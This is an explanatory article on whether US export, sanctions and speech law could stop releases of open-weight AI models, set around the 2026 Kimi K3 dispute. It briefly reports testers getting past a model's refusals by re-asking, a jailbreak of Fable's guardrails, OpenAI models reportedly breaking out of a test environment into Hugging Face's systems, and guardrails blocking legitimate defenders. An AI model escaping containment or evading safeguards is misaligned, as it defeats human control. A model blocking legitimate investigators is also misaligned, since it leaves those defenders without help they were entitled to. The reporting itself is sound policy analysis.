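# Can the law prohibit the release of future open-weight AI models?

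## What a ban on future open-weight models would forbid

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers it learned during training, for anyone to download. The weights and the architecture, which specifies how those numbers combine, are enough to run the model. Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and the models of the Chinese company DeepSeek are open-weight. Anthropic, by contrast, keeps Claude's weights private and sells access to the model.

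In the summer of 2026, officials in Washington talked openly about acting against Chinese open-weight models, and people on all sides began to argue about "a ban". The word covers several possible laws that would bind different people, and some of these laws would be much easier to defend in court than others.

### Release, successors and derivatives

Release means putting a model's weights up for public download, whatever the licence and however much the developer discloses about how the model was made. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the account of training data that the standard definition of open source requires. Kimi K3, the Chinese model at the centre of the 2026 dispute, is an open-weight model even though its licence makes large hosting businesses negotiate a separate agreement with its developer, Moonshot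 AI. It is very large, with 2.8 trillion parameters (another word for weights) according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), but it is still a set of files that people can copy.

A successor is a later model from the same developer or of the same kind, whether the developer trains it from scratch or builds it on an earlier one. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were released on 4 November 2026, is a successor to K3. A derivative is a model made by changing published weights, such as by fine-tuning them (training them further on a small set of examples), merging them with another model's weights or compressing them. A model can be both, since a developer may make its next model by fine-tuning its last. Anyone with a copy of the weights and some hardware can make a derivative, but the developer decides whether a successor appears.

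Closed developers control access to their models, so they can monitor use, screen requests, ban users, repair weaknesses and withdraw a model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), points out that publishing the weights ends these options permanently, because people can share the files and run them on private machines that nobody else can monitor. The remaining safeguard is refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, but a person who holds the weights can often reverse it. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) adds that jailbreaking, which means wording prompts to get round a model's refusals, also works. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

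Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the industry's open letter against restriction, concedes that weights leave the developer's control on release and that modified versions are hard to trace. So a law against publication has to work before the upload. Afterwards a government can only pursue copies and the people who hold them, as has been the case with K3 since July 2026.

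### Four acts a law could forbid

A law could forbid training a model, publishing its weights, hosting copies of them, or using the model.

A rule on training binds the developer and, in practice, its chip suppliers. It is broader than a ban on open weights because it also stops the closed version of a model. The United States already applies an indirect version to Chinese companies. In November 2026 it announced a rule to restrict their remote access to advanced chips, and Moonshot dropped a plan to use Nvidia processors in an Indonesian data centre, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. Moonshot can still publish any model it trains.

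Most people who hear "ban" probably picture a rule against publishing weights. Such a rule would stop a developer from uploading a model's weights but leave it free to train the model and sell access to it. Someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model and uploads the result is also publishing weights, so a rule that covered derivatives would bind many people who have never trained a model from scratch.

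Services such as Hugging Face host models by storing their weights for download. A host is not the model's developer and may be in a different country. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) describes reports that the Trump administration was considering an executive order to make US companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Such an order would have to define hosting carefully, since the word could also cover inference providers, which run a model on their own machines and sell access to it.

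A rule on use would bind everyone who runs the model, from a bank to a student with enough hardware. Governments can restrict use most freely when they are the user. According to Sharma, every restriction that Congress had enacted by September 2026 worked through the government's own purchasing. For example, the defence budget bill of December 2025 gave the Pentagon 30 days to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems.

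These rules would affect different companies, as Kimi K3 shows. Its developer, Moonshot, is based in Beijing, so a US rule against publishing weights would have little practical effect on it. The same rule would bind Amazon, whose Ergo, released on 1 December 2026, leads the American open-weight models compared in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). A US hosting rule that covered only Chinese models would remove K3 from American servers without restricting Ergo. A rule on use would affect American businesses that chose K3 for its price, and nobody abroad. Someone who wants to punish Moonshot is therefore asking for a different law from someone who wants to keep hacking tools off the internet, even if both say "ban open weights".

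### The dispute over Kimi K3

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI called for a study of open weights, which was carried out by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency within the Commerce Department. Its July 2024 report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, advised monitoring instead of restriction. The agency found too little evidence either to justify limits on the models available then or to rule out limits on later ones. It recommended that the government gather evidence, evaluate it and keep the ability to act.

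Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to release the weights on 27 July. Uren (2026) reports in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that K3 ranked third on one independent index of model ability, second on another and first on a test of web design work. Within about a week, Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, accused Moonshot of "large-scale, covert industrial distillation". Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table."

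The Entity List is the Commerce Department's register of foreign parties to which exporters may send US goods, software and technology only with a licence. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that a government panel had already approved adding DeepSeek and more than a hundred other Chinese firms, but that the administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing. On its face, the list governs what people send to a company, and downloading a file that the company has published is a different act. The effect of a listing on open weights is therefore less clear than the July coverage suggested. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) described a listing as effectively barring US companies from the listed firms' models without a licence.

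The officials' complaint was also mainly about how Moonshot had trained K3, so Kratsios would have had the same grievance if the model had stayed closed. Uren cites Dean Ball of OpenAI, who doubted that distillation could account for K3's performance, so it may explain less than Kratsios suggested.

Industry saw the threat as aimed at open weights in general. The letter of 24 July, led by Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang and signed by more than 230 companies and organisations, asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". Google and OpenAI signed. OpenAI's signature was a little surprising, because two days earlier Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had grouped it with Anthropic among the companies that stood to gain from closer scrutiny of open models. Anthropic was the only frontier laboratory that declined to sign, according to Axios'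 *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied on 27 July, the day Moonshot published the weights. He wrote that Anthropic had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He thought a ban on use by US businesses would not stop the people who would misuse a model for cyberattacks or biological attacks, because they are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses. He asked for tighter chip controls, a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release.

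Amodei's denial is consistent with that last request, but the request is closer to a ban than the denial suggests. He did not say what should happen to a model that fails the tests. If its developer may not publish the weights, then mandatory testing is a ban on publishing with an exemption for models that pass, and a court would probably view it that way.

No general ban followed. In early August, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the White House was planning a voluntary review of advanced models that would exempt open ones. Eight days later, *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (PYMNTS, 2026) said the administration was reportedly preparing to include powerful open models. Mozilla wrote in September that Washington had "debated a ban and declined it". By then, members of Congress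 had proposals for mandatory testing, and Beijing was reportedly considering export limits on Chinese companies' best weights.

### How far open models trail

The gap between open models and the best closed ones determines how long a government has to decide. In July, AISI estimated the gap at four to seven months, for hacking ability only. Its testers gave two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 70 short security tasks, with five attempts at each. The tasks ranged from ones suited to a technically minded beginner to ones suited to a specialist with ten years' experience. The testers then looked for closed models with about the same success rate and compared release dates. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February.

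The seven-month end of the range comes from simulated computer networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. One of them requires a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, and GLM-5.2 got as far on it as Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks, and because a model that is good at hacking may still stall if it plans badly over long tasks. Either way, the gap had narrowed from the six to ten months that AISI measured through most of 2025.

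K3 came out too late for that study, so AISI tested it jointly with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. CAISI (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 of the same attack on average, against 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models. It finished the attack once in ten tries. On 41 tasks built from real flaws in browser software, K3 never ran code of its own choosing, while the best models did so on 20 tasks on average. So K3 was some way behind the best models in hacking, although general rankings put it near the top at the time. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack or the browser tasks.

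Later figures differ partly because they measure different things. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average lag in general ability since January 2026 at four months. Its figure for hacking alone is six to seven months, with the newer GLM-5.3 as the leading open model, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Raschka took the leading open models on 3 December 2026 and looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached the same general score, which was 93 days earlier for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 days earlier for Ergo. Laboratories may have had private models at that level sooner, so these two lags are best read as minimums.

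If the lag between closed and open models holds, a law meant to prevent the open release of models as capable as the closed models of December 2026 would have to be in force by the middle of 2027, and possibly by March, which gives a legislature little time. A law that covered only American developers would not cover the developer of the leading open model, which is Chinese.

### The arguments for and against restriction

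Henry Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, says the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". He argues in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that attackers adapt faster than defenders: a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Because nobody can recall a release, one bad decision does lasting harm. Amodei makes a similar point about biology, though he does not conclude that governments should ban open weights. He argues that a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while defences against a pandemic take years to build. These are arguments against publishing dangerous models, whoever makes them, and they give no particular support to a rule against Americans using Chinese ones.

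Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, argues that openness helps defenders, and that the systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. His company relied on an open-weight model after OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into its systems in July 2026. Staff first tried to analyse the break-in with closed frontier models, but the safety guardrails obstructed them because the models' developers could not tell an investigator from an attacker. They then ran GLM-5.2 on their own hardware to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, and by their account did in hours what would usually take days. The industry letter makes the broader argument that defenders need models about as good as the attackers'.

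The Hugging Face episode is good evidence that an open model can help an expert defender, but much weaker evidence that defenders gain more than attackers overall. A hospital's IT department, for example, is unlikely to have Hugging Face's expertise. Closed laboratories can also give vetted security firms special access, as Anthropic and OpenAI both do, although the firms then depend on the laboratories' permission. By the end of October, a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures had led Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about open models, to publish *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026). Lambert saw that emergency responders were strained, but also that the system was working as people rushed to patch. The balance between attackers and defenders may well differ by field, since a software patch can spread far faster than a vaccine.

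Critics also object to a ban on economic grounds. Harry Godfrey, whose Little Tech Association represents nearly 200 startups, called a ban "an existential threat to hundreds of companies", in ChinaTechNews' *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026). David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, suspects regulatory capture, in which safety rules end up protecting the largest companies from competitors. These objections are strongest against a rule on hosting or use, which would affect customers directly. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that banning open models is a terrible idea, but that this does not exempt them from the duties to reduce risk that closed models ought to carry.

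### Legal forms and the two speech tests

In the United States, a restriction can be a statute, a regulation, an agency order or an executive order. A statute is a law that Congress passes, normally with the president's signature. A regulation is a general rule that an agency writes under powers from a statute, usually after publishing a draft and taking comments. An agency order also depends on a statute, but it applies to a named party and can take effect at once. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes one from June 2026, when the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence for two closed models. An executive order is the president's instruction to the agencies, and it can only use powers that the Constitution or a statute provides.

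The First Amendment limits all of these forms. When a law burdens speech, US courts mostly apply one of two tests. They usually apply strict scrutiny to laws that single out speech for its content. The government must show that the law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means, and most laws fail. Courts apply intermediate scrutiny to laws that burden speech while aiming at something else. The government must then show that the law serves an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary.

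Either test applies to weights only if publishing them counts as speech. Of restrictions on the four acts, a ban on publishing is the most open to challenge on that ground, and limits on chips or on what the Pentagon installs are the least. Sharma suspects that a true ban on downloads would be unlawful, and thinks this is why Congress has restricted only the government's own purchases.

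## Which existing US powers could stop a release

Congress has not expressly authorized any agency to forbid the publication of a model's weights, so an administration that wanted to stop a release would have to use a statute written for another purpose. The plausible candidates are export control law, economic sanctions law, and rules on foreign information technology that are based on the sanctions law. Export controls are the strongest of these, but mainly against an American developer that has not yet published the weights. Once weights are on a public website, exemptions meant to protect the free flow of published information limit all of these powers.

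### Export controls and published files

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) lets the Commerce Department control what leaves the country. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does this through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover physical goods, software and "technology", meaning information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. An exporter needs a licence if BIS lists the item as controlled for that destination, or if it restricts the buyer or the intended use. Sending a file abroad counts as an export. So does releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States, which lawyers call a deemed export.

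The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) mostly do not treat posting weights on a public website as an export, even though anyone in the world can download them. Under *§ 734.7 Published*, in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, unclassified technology or software falls outside the EAR once someone has made it "available to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination". The section lists posting on an open website as one way to do this, along with libraries, open conferences and subscriptions that anyone can buy.

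Some open-weight models fit this exclusion better than others. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the permissive MIT licence, as Graylin and Rosenwasser note in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (2026). That licence lets anyone pass the files on. Kimi K3's licence has special terms for large hosting businesses, which arguably restrict further dissemination. That argument is probably weak, since anyone can still download K3, but the government could use it against an American developer with a similar licence.

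BIS first put model weights on its control list in the short-lived AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, but it left out open models, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* says the practical reason is that nobody can contain the files after publication.

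BIS can narrow the exclusion by regulation, though, and the present text has two exceptions, the older of which concerns encryption. President Clinton's 1996 order, now a note in the U.S. Code, required controls on encryption software because of its "functional capacity", regardless of any informational value. Published encryption software still comes under the EAR unless its source code meets certain conditions. Those conditions are now easy to meet, partly because of *Bernstein*, a lawsuit over whether source code is speech. Developers used to have to email the government the address of any encryption source code they posted. A 2021 rule in the Federal Register, *Export Administration Regulations Implementation of Wassenaar Arrangement 2019 Plenary Decisions*, limited that duty to non-standard cryptography.

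The other exception is a closer analogy for weights. It covers only files that are "ready for insertion" into a 3D printer or a computer-controlled machine tool to make a firearm or its frame. Such files stay under the EAR even after someone posts them on the internet. BIS wrote this exception in January 2020, and it took effect in May 2021 after an appeals court lifted an injunction, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2021). Weights are similar because a person with the right hardware can load them and run the model without understanding the file.

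BIS could write a third exception for, say, the weights of models above a certain level of hacking ability. This would bring the weights back under the EAR but would not by itself create a licence requirement, so BIS would also have to list them as controlled. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points to a holding category, 0Y521, that BIS could use for this. Neither step would normally require public comment. The Administrative Procedure Act usually makes agencies consult the public and lets people sue over arbitrary decisions, but most of what Commerce does under ECRA is exempt from it, according to Midpage's *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd*.

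One relevant limit in ECRA bars Commerce from controlling anything that the sanctions statute, IEEPA, exempts from control, including "informational materials". The limit appears in the U.S. Code's *§ 4812. Authority of the President* and the section after it, which set out Commerce's powers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* treats this as a limit that IEEPA has and the EAR lack, but the text of ECRA carries it over. If weights are informational materials, BIS may be unable to control them even after rewriting its own exclusion.

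All of this concerns weights that are already published. Weights on an American developer's private servers are within the EAR, and Commerce could require a licence to export them. The regulation does not settle whether publishing them online without that licence would be an unlicensed export or would take them outside the EAR at the moment of upload. Few developers would want to take the risk, since a wilful violation of ECRA carries up to 20 years in prison.

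### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

The first AI models that Commerce placed under export controls were closed. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its most capable models at the time. Lutnick told the company that it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to them, and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees, although permanent residents do not count as foreign under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

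Lawyers call this kind of document an "is informed" letter. ECRA lets Commerce notify a single company that a particular export needs a licence, so the department does not have to write a general rule first. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Those letters usually concern particular buyers, but Lutnick's covered every foreign national, which was unprecedented.

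Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The company said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had received no specific details of the national security concern. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported that the letter did mention a risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models.

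The immediate cause was a jailbreak, which David Sacks and Anthropic described differently (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had shown a way past Fable's guardrails that amounted to an operable cyber weapon. He said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique had found a handful of minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find.

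#### The legal grounds

Lutnick cited two legal grounds, and both have gaps. One is an EAR section that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries. It is hard to see how that supports requiring a licence for a customer in Canada.

The other ground is ECRA's section on emerging technologies, § 4817 of the U.S. Code. It lets Commerce impose interim controls, including by individual notice, on technology that an interagency process has identified as essential to national security. That process must include a public comment period. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to, according to S&P Global (2026). That is hard to reconcile with § 4817, although Commerce could perhaps rely on its general power to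 send notices. Two House Democrats and two House Republicans had already asked Lutnick about the missing process and whether open-weight models with the same abilities remained unrestricted (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

#### Whether access is an export

The larger dispute was about whether letting someone use a model counts as exporting it. A Fable user sends a prompt and receives an answer, but never sees the weights, architecture or source code. The Harvard essay argues that this is not a "release" of technology, which a deemed export requires, because BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology does not reveal the technology. Mayer Brown adds that BIS did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export in advisory opinions published in 2009, 2011 and 2014, and that companies have relied on those opinions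 since. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to bring foreign remote access under export controls, which would have been largely unnecessary if Commerce already had that power.

Commerce's best reply is that if a rival can train its own model on Fable's answers, which is called distillation, then each answer arguably gives away a small part of Fable. The Harvard essay responds by comparing the answers to object code, the form of a program that a computer executes. Skilled people can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, but the EAR do not treat giving object code to a foreign national in the United States as a deemed export.

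Rozenshtein suggests the government could also argue that a single answer is itself controlled technology if it contains information necessary for, say, software that carries out cyberattacks. That would justify blocking some answers, but Lutnick had restricted whole models, so he would also have had to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably catch the dangerous answers.

No court resolved any of this. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded the government's powers under the export and emergency statutes, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Three days later, Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He withdrew the whole requirement on 30 June, 18 days after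 imposing it, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The German broadcaster DW reported that Anthropic had first agreed to look for and address security risks and cooperate with the government. Legion then dropped its case, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026).

#### What the order means for unpublished weights

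The order is more worrying for an American developer about to publish weights than its legal weaknesses suggest. The best argument against it was that access to a model is not an export, which does not help a developer who is handing over the model itself. Rozenshtein calls weights the "cleanest fit" for export controls because they are the actual technology, and the Harvard Law Review essay agrees that giving someone access to weights is probably a release. Commerce could quickly send a developer a letter, and the developer would have to hold back the upload while it argued about the interagency process, informational materials and the First Amendment.

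Anthropic could turn Fable off after the letter arrived and turn it back on when Lutnick relented. A letter about open weights, however, would have to arrive before the upload, so Commerce would need to know a release was coming and have some idea of what the model could do.

A letter like this would also not affect foreign releases. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 on 13 June, the day after the order, and advertised it as one that customers could run on their own hardware. Graylin and Rosenwasser think the timing was deliberate.

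### What an Entity List entry would change

ECRA tells Commerce to restrict exports of controlled items *to* the foreign parties on its list. In *Changji Esquel Textile Co. v. Raimondo* (2022), the D.C. Circuit likewise treated the list as a restriction on what those parties can receive. An American company that downloads a listed Chinese laboratory's model sends the laboratory nothing that the EAR control, so the statute does not support the claim, which SiliconANGLE took from Axios, that a listing would bar American companies from the laboratory's models.

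The Commerce Department put Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, on the Entity List in January 2025, but Americans kept downloading its models. If the listing barred them from doing so, Hugging Face, an American company, would have needed a licence to use Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in its July investigation.

A listed laboratory cannot receive American chips or unpublished American software without a licence. An American engineer who privately sent it controlled technical help could break the rules, but the exclusion for published technology would normally protect the same help if the engineer posted it publicly.

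A more inventive theory relies on the EAR's ban on using an item while knowing that someone broke the export rules in connection with it. Commerce relied on this ban in May 2025, when it warned companies that using some of Huawei's AI chips could be illegal because Huawei had probably made them with American technology and without a licence. Officials might argue that the ban also covers weights trained on smuggled chips. But it applies only to items that are subject to the EAR, and published software is not, so the theory would fail unless BIS first narrowed the exclusion for published software.

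Khawam concludes that export controls can still reduce the risks of open weights, but "only at the right chokepoints". Chips are the obvious chokepoint. In November 2026, Commerce announced a rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), that requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre in any country if the exporter knows it will supply a significant volume of computing power to a company headquartered in China. Data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days to get a licence if they want to continue.

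BIS attached this requirement mainly to chip exports and transfers, so it had less need to argue that remote use is an export. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule may well delay the next Chinese models.

### Sanctions and informational materials

Sanctions, which Bessent had threatened in July, would come much closer to what the press expected from the Entity List. Under IEEPA, the president can declare a national emergency over a foreign threat and then block or prohibit transactions in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) keeps the list of blocked persons. Americans may not buy from a blocked company, sell to it, pay it or sign contracts with it.

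The Berman Amendment, which Congress passed in 1988, bars the president from using IEEPA to regulate or prohibit, even indirectly, the import or export of "information or informational materials". In 1994 Congress extended it to every format and means of transmission. The Treasury's definition, in § 560.315 of the Code of Federal Regulations, is expressly open-ended and gives publications, films, photographs, CD-ROMs, artworks and news feeds as examples.

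It is unclear whether weights are informational materials. They are numbers in a file that anyone can read, copy and study, and the amendment applies whatever the format. But hardly anyone downloads weights to read them. People want them for what they do on a computer, and Clinton's order controlled encryption software on that basis. Legion argued in its complaint that Fable and its outputs were informational materials, but the case ended before a judge ruled on this.

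The nearest precedents are from 2020, when the Trump administration used IEEPA to forbid app stores to distribute TikTok. Federal judges in Washington and Pennsylvania blocked the ban, reasoning that the videos on TikTok were informational materials and that banning the app would indirectly restrict them. These rulings only partly support a defense of open weights, because the judges were protecting the videos and not the app's code. They do suggest that a court would not accept the claim that the government was only regulating business transactions.

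The amendment's protection has an exception for exports that the government controls on certain other grounds, chiefly national security. Commerce could try to use this exception against an American developer by first controlling the weights, then arguing that the control had removed the protection. That argument is nearly circular, and it would leave ECRA's own limit with little effect. The exception also refers to parts of a 1979 export law that Congress mostly repealed in 2018, so its application to newer controls is unclear. Because it covers only exports, it would not apply to an American who downloads Kimi K3, which is an import. To restrict that download, the government would have to argue that K3's weights are not informational materials at all.

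A ruling about cryptocurrency raises a separate difficulty. In 2022 OFAC sanctioned Tornado Cash, a service that pools deposits to hide where they came from, after North Korean hackers laundered money through it. Much of the service consists of programs that run automatically on the Ethereum blockchain and that nobody, including their developers, can alter or remove. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held that these programs were not "property" under IEEPA because nobody could own them or prevent others from using them. The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its list in March 2025.

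Published weights resemble the Tornado Cash code in that Moonshot cannot retrieve the copies of K3 that people have downloaded, but Moonshot still claims legal rights over those copies. Under its licence, Moonshot has a say over which large businesses may host K3, and a right to exclude others is close to what the Fifth Circuit found missing in *Van Loon*, the Tornado Cash case. IEEPA also covers property in which a foreigner has "any interest". *Van Loon* would probably be more useful to people running a model whose developer had given up all its rights.

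The Tornado Cash sanctions also suggest what would happen before any court ruled. GitHub, the main website for sharing code, took down the project's code soon after OFAC announced the sanctions. The following month OFAC said that Americans could lawfully copy, post and teach from the open-source code, and GitHub restored it. If OFAC treated weights the same way, Americans could still download K3 after sanctions on Moonshot. The sanctions would stop them from paying Moonshot for access to its own servers, and might stop large hosts from signing the agreement that K3's licence requires.

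In February 2026, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that IEEPA does not let the president impose tariffs. The government had relied on the power to "regulate" imports, and the majority found that this did not include a power to tax them. The ruling would be of limited help in challenging a ban on weights, because IEEPA also expressly lets the president "prohibit" transactions. The Berman Amendment, a specific limit in the statute's text, would help more.

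### The power over foreign information technology

Commerce has another power under IEEPA that, in theory, suits Chinese weights better than ordinary sanctions do. In 2019, President Trump issued Executive Order 13873, which declared an emergency over foreign adversaries' exploitation of American information and communications technology. Under the rules that followed, Commerce can prohibit transactions that pose an undue or unacceptable risk and involve technology from companies under the control or jurisdiction of an adversary, including China and Russia. Transactions include importing, installing and using the technology, as well as hosting applications for consumers to download. The effect on hosts and cloud companies would depend on how Commerce wrote the prohibition.

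Commerce used this power against a single company for the first time in June 2024, when it banned the Russian antivirus maker Kaspersky from selling its software in the United States. New sales had to stop on 20 July and updates on 29 September. Commerce reasoned that the Russian government could compel Kaspersky to hand over customers' data, or to use its access to their computers to install malicious code. People who already had the software could keep using it without penalty, but without updates it soon protected them poorly. Kaspersky began to close its American business within weeks of the ban.

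A similar order against Moonshot could cover K3 and, depending on its wording, later models. Commerce would need different reasoning, though, because antivirus software has deep access to a computer and depends on constant contact with its maker, while a copy of K3 on an American company's own server need never contact Moonshot. Commerce would need evidence of dangers in the weights themselves, such as a hidden tendency to write insecure code in certain circumstances.

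The order would also have to comply with the Berman Amendment, because Commerce's power comes from IEEPA. The 2020 TikTok ban relied on the same emergency declaration, and the amendment stopped it. Because Kaspersky withdrew, its case gives little guidance on whether software alone is informational material. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, the 2019 order is a poor basis for restricting Fable, since it concerns imports from adversaries and Fable is an American export. For the same reason, the order can't be used against American open-weight developers such as Amazon.

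### The voluntary system

The administration has not used any of these powers against open weights, and its main system for reviewing new models is voluntary. Executive Order 14409, of 2 June 2026, invites developers to give the government 30 days to review a model's hacking abilities before release. Graylin and Rosenwasser note that the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

Conflicting reports in August left it unclear whether the review covers open weights. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish the framework. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still asked which models the framework covered.

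Conner calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. On 26 June, for example, while the order against Anthropic was still in force, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of partners that the government had approved, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. OpenAI had good reason to do this voluntarily, because it had just seen Anthropic lose its best models for two weeks.

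The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September, is voluntary too. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI.) Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). An auditor could examine how Meta or Nvidia decides to publish weights, but the commitments cover internal controls and do not forbid publication. The six companies do not include Amazon, which develops Ergo, or any Chinese developer.

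So far the administration's restraint towards American open models has been more a matter of policy than of law. In August 2025 Kratsios opposed export controls on open weights and wrote that America needed to offer "the best open models", according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025). His accusations against Moonshot a year later are consistent with that position, but a policy can change faster than a statute. If the policy changed, a review that included open models would give Commerce the advance notice it needs to send a letter like Lutnick's.

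### How far agencies can stretch old statutes

Courts have become less willing to let agencies claim new powers under old laws. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court stopped deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, so judges now decide for themselves what the statute means. Under the major questions doctrine, which the Court applied by name in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency that claims power over a matter of vast economic or political significance must also show that Congress clearly authorised it.

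A rule against publishing American weights would be a good candidate for the major questions doctrine. It would use an export law to stop Americans from sharing files with other Americans, in an industry that Congress is actively debating how to regulate. The government would reply that courts should defer to it more on national security. Three of the six justices in the *Learning Resources* majority relied on the doctrine and refused to make an exception for emergencies or foreign affairs. The other three reached the same result through ordinary statutory interpretation, so it is not settled how much force the doctrine has in this area.

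*Loper Bright* also matters less for export controls than for sanctions. The Court based its ruling on the Administrative Procedure Act, and most decisions under ECRA are exempt from that act. The Fifth Circuit could apply *Loper Bright* in *Van Loon* because no such exemption covers OFAC. A company challenging BIS usually has to show that the agency plainly exceeded its powers, which is much harder than showing that it misread a statute. The Xinjiang mill in the D.C. Circuit's case made such a challenge, arguing that ECRA gave Commerce no power to list it over forced labour, but the court refused to suspend the listing.

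Moloney (2025) has the opposite worry, that courts will cut back BIS's authority just as new security threats emerge, because the bureau depends heavily on broad terms such as "national security". Moloney also concedes that Entity List decisions often lack transparency and receive little judicial review. An American developer that received a letter about its weights could still make two arguments based on fairly specific text, one about the missing interagency process and one about the exemption for informational materials. But ECRA's exemption from ordinary review does not extend to constitutional claims, so the developer's lawyers would probably begin with the First Amendment.

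## Whether publishing weights is protected speech

A court hearing a First Amendment challenge to a ban on releasing weights would have to decide whether the amendment covers their publication and, if so, how strictly to examine the ban. The amendment covers burning a flag in protest because the act expresses a message, but it doesn't cover burning rubbish to get rid of it. If publishing weights isn't covered, the government needs only a rational reason for the ban, and it would almost certainly have one. Even if publication is covered, the ban could survive intermediate or strict scrutiny.

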